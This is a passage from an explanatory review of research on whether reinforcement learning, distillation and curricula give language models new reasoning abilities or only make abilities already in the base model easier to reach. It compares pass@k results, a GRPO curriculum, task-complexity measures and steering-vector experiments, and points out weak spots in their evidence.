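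More tries also mean more lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 23% chance of solving a given problem at least once in 256 tries, and a 64% chance in 1,024. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were five of six and four of six. Guessing therefore explains little of the base model's success on these problems, though the AIME sample is tiny. Programming tests give similar results and are much harder to pass by luck.

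Another objection is that a large enough $k$ makes the test meaningless, since even random tokens would eventually spell out a proof. Yue and colleagues reply that the base models succeeded within 128 to 1,024 tries, which is a practical number. That is a fair reply if the question is what the base model can produce. But RL has made a real difference for a user who needs one answer and can't check it, because that user couldn't pick out a correct solution from 1,000 attempts.

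The RL-trained models may also score lower than the base models at large $k$ simply because their answers are less varied. Yue and colleagues raised the RL-trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. This helped slightly, but the base model still scored higher, so the lower entropy explains only part of the gap.

Finally, the RL training may have been too short to add new abilities. In one of Yue and colleagues' runs, further training made the pattern stronger, raising pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. They didn't test whether a much larger run would reverse this. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which longer, carefully controlled RL expanded the range of problems a model could solve. It also cites studies that score the reasoning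 as well as the answer and reach more favourable conclusions about RLVR.

### A curriculum that moves the boundary

Cai and colleagues' own experiments, published in June 2026, start from a weakness in GRPO. This method samples a group of answers to each problem, gives each answer a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0, and compares it with the group:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r+\epsilon}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the group's average reward, $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of its rewards and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive $\hat A_i$ more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If every answer fails, every $\hat A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. Ordinary RLVR therefore can't use problems that are slightly too hard for the model.

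The curriculum has three rounds. In each, the researchers sample the model up to 256 times per problem to find problems it rarely or never solves. A teacher model writes structured solutions for 20 to 43 of these problems, and the model trains on them. GRPO training then continues on a wider range of difficult problems.

Across five models and three mathematics tests, the curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Cai and colleagues also count 538 problems that the starting models failed in all 256 tries, and report that 226 of them became solvable. That count is less reliable because it includes 86 unsolved problems for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, while the model's reported pass@256 scores imply only about 53.

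The result shows that training that includes RL can extend the set of problems a model can solve in 256 tries. But each round began with the teacher's solutions, so the result doesn't show that rewards alone can do this. There was also no comparison with a model trained only on those solutions, so we can't tell how much GRPO contributed.

Some of the gain may not reflect better mathematical ability. At least three of the five starting models were already post-trained. One of these, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, is a reasoning model, yet it solved only 15.2% of Math-500 on the first try. A smaller DeepSeek reasoning model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 93.4% in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025). The 8B model's much lower score suggests that its answers were cut off or that the grading program couldn't read them, and the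 curriculum may have partly fixed that.

A model may also be able to solve a problem counted as unsolved. If it fails 256 independent tries, its true success rate could still be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. A problem with a success rate of 0.5% would go unsolved in 256 tries about 28% of the time, so a few problems will switch between solved and unsolved by chance.

### Measuring how much help the base model needs

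Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace "does the model have this ability?" with a question about quantity. They ask how much information someone must add to the model to reach a given score. They define the complexity of task $T$ at score $\delta$, given a model with weights $\theta$, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model and scores at least $\delta$:

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\text{length}(P):\text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

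where $P_\theta$ is program $P$ with access to the weights. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that, for many difficult tasks, a short program is enough once it can use a pretrained model.

The program can contain a prompt, training examples or the weights of an adapter. All three count towards its length, but standard software libraries don't. The earlier kinds of evidence can therefore be compared on one scale. The researchers use the model itself to compress the prompts and examples, since text that a model predicts well takes few bits to store. Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, training examples among medium ones and adapters among the longest.

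The table shows some of the results for base models. In the main experiments, the base models were checkpoints from the end of general pretraining, before mid-training. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a reference translation.

| Base model | Task | Program length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | GSM8K | 545 bytes | 72.2% |
| Olmo 3 32B | GSM8K | 151 kilobytes | 78.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | English to French | 499 bytes | 34.4 BLEU |
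| Olmo 3 7B | IFEval | 3.1 megabytes | 68.5% |
| SmolLM3 3B | GSM8K | 6.2 gigabytes | 58.4% |

Without such programs, the base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems, and Olmo 3 7B scored 22.6 BLEU. About 500 bytes accounted for most of the difference for Olmo 3 32B.

Post-trained models needed far shorter programs. Beyond about 10,000 bits, or 1.25 kilobytes, extra length hardly improved their scores, and the paper's conclusion puts the requirement at under a kilobyte. Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this as post-training making existing abilities easier to reach. They acknowledge that it could also be because the post-training data included the training sets for both GSM8K and IFEval, so the tuned weights may already contain the information that the base model's program had to supply.

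All these lengths are upper bounds, because a better prompt or a smaller adapter might exist. No algorithm can find the shortest program in general, so researchers can only report the shortest working program they have tried. The 6.2-gigabyte figure looks especially loose, because it is about the size of all 3 billion weights stored at 16 bits each. The compressed training data came to only about 4 megabytes, so a program that stored the data and repeated the training would, in principle, be less than a thousandth as long.

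The bounds can therefore show that a base model needs little help, but they can't prove that it needs a lot. SmolLM3's best GSM8K score rose from 58.4% before post-training to 82.8% after. Post-training might have added something, or people might not have found the right program for the base model.

The definition also answers some critics. Raghavendra and colleagues showed that accuracy keeps rising with more examples, but under this definition that means only that higher scores need longer programs. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) had defined superficial knowledge as what a model can show when only its output layer is retrained, and by that standard reasoning tasks need more than superficial knowledge. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to restrict the definition to the output layer, and they found that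 retraining that layer in Olmo 3 7B gave neither short programs nor high scores.

But a short program isn't always superficial, because it can add something the model did not know. For example, the rules of an invented board game might fit in 500 bytes, and no model could play the game without them. Vergara-Browne and colleagues set no length at which a program stops being superficial, and prefer to report how scores change with length.

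### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base

Venhoff and colleagues looked for reusable pieces of reasoning inside base models. They studied nine pairs of a base model and a reasoning model trained from it. Four of the reasoning models were trained with RL alone, four with distillation, and one, QwQ-32B, with SFT on reasoning examples followed by RL.

They first trained a small sparse autoencoder on the reasoning model's activations, averaged over each sentence. The autoencoder sorted the model's sentences into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category, they trained a steering vector, a direction that pushes the base model towards that kind of step.

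The base model then writes the answer while the reasoning model reads along. Where both would choose the same next token, the base model continues unaided. Where they disagree, the reasoning model's activations determine the category, and the program adds the matching vector to the base model's activations. A small network sets the strength. The measure of success is the share of the accuracy gap that this hybrid closes:

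$$R=\frac{S(\text{hybrid})-S(\text{base})}{S(\text{reasoning})-S(\text{base})}$$

On three sets of mathematics problems, the hybrids closed an average of 76% of the gap for the RL-trained models. The paper gives 11% for the others, which matches its table only if QwQ-32B is counted among them. The four distilled models alone average 8.5%. Three of the pairs are the fairest comparison because they share the base model Qwen2.5-32B.

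| Reasoning model | Training | Math-500: base | Math-500: hybrid | Math-500: reasoning | Gap closed: Math-500 | Gap closed: GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | RL | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% | 94% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% | 32% |
| QwQ-32B | SFT, then RL | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% | 29% |

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use steps that its base model can already perform, while distillation teaches new steps. In the RL-trained pairs, steering affected only about 5% to 12% of tokens. Control tests on two of these pairs also support the method. The full procedure closed about 77% of the gap on Math-500 and GSM8K, while choosing categories at random closed 20% to 28%, and using random vectors lowered accuracy below the base model's.

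However, the hybrid still depends on the reasoning model, which has to run throughout to decide when and how to intervene. Venhoff and colleagues argue that the interventions are too sparse to pass on the answers, but their number alone doesn't rule this out. Choosing among 15 categories at 120 places in a 1,000-token response could convey up to about 470 bits, and a three-digit answer needs only 10. General-purpose vectors seem unlikely to work this way, but a decision rule that doesn't need the reasoning model would be a better test.

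The base scores may also understate what the base models can do. Their prompts included no worked examples, and 69.5% on grade-school problems seems low for Qwen2.5-32B. Some of the gap that the hybrids closed could come from base models failing to lay out or finish an answer, which a better prompt might also have fixed.

Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that, for distilled models, a small share could mean either that the training added new ways of reasoning or that a few steering vectors can't reproduce what it changed. Yue and colleagues found that distillation raises pass@k at every $k$, which makes the first explanation more plausible. The hybrids for larger distilled models also closed more of the gap, perhaps because larger base models can already use more of the teacher's methods.

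### What would count as a new ability

The definitions call for different evidence, and each has its own way of being wrong.

| Definition of having an ability | Evidence that tuning added it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The base model needs only the right format | Accuracy keeps rising after formatting errors stop falling | The model may only be getting more reliable |
| The base model succeeds within $k$ tries | The tuned model solves problems that the base model fails in all $k$ tries | The result depends on $k$, and some successes are guesses |
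| A short program brings the base model to the target score | Only long programs reach that score | A shorter program may exist, and a short one may supply something new |
| Steering brings out the behaviour in the base model | Steering closes little of the gap | The steering method may be too weak |

Under the last three definitions, one clear success by the base model is enough to show that it could already do the task, but a failure shows only that a particular prompt, number of tries or steering method didn't work. The claim that tuning added an ability is therefore always provisional, and researchers should report the methods and budget they used to look for the ability in the base model.

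The definitions can also give different answers for the same result. Suppose a base model solves a type of problem once in 10,000 tries, and RL raises this to once in two. The base model has only a 2.5% chance of solving a given problem in 256 tries, which makes the ability look new, but it would almost certainly succeed in 100,000 tries, which makes the ability look old. If someone finds a 500-byte prompt that raises the base model's success rate to one in two, the ability would also count as old under the task-complexity account, unless the prompt reveals the method.

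Which definition to use depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone choosing a model to answer questions cares most about success on the first try, so RL that raises it has added something useful even if pass@1,000 falls. A developer deciding whether to release a base model's weights needs to know what a determined user could get out of it with many tries, a clever prompt or light training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest task complexity for this purpose, because it measures how much easier a dangerous task becomes with access to the weights.
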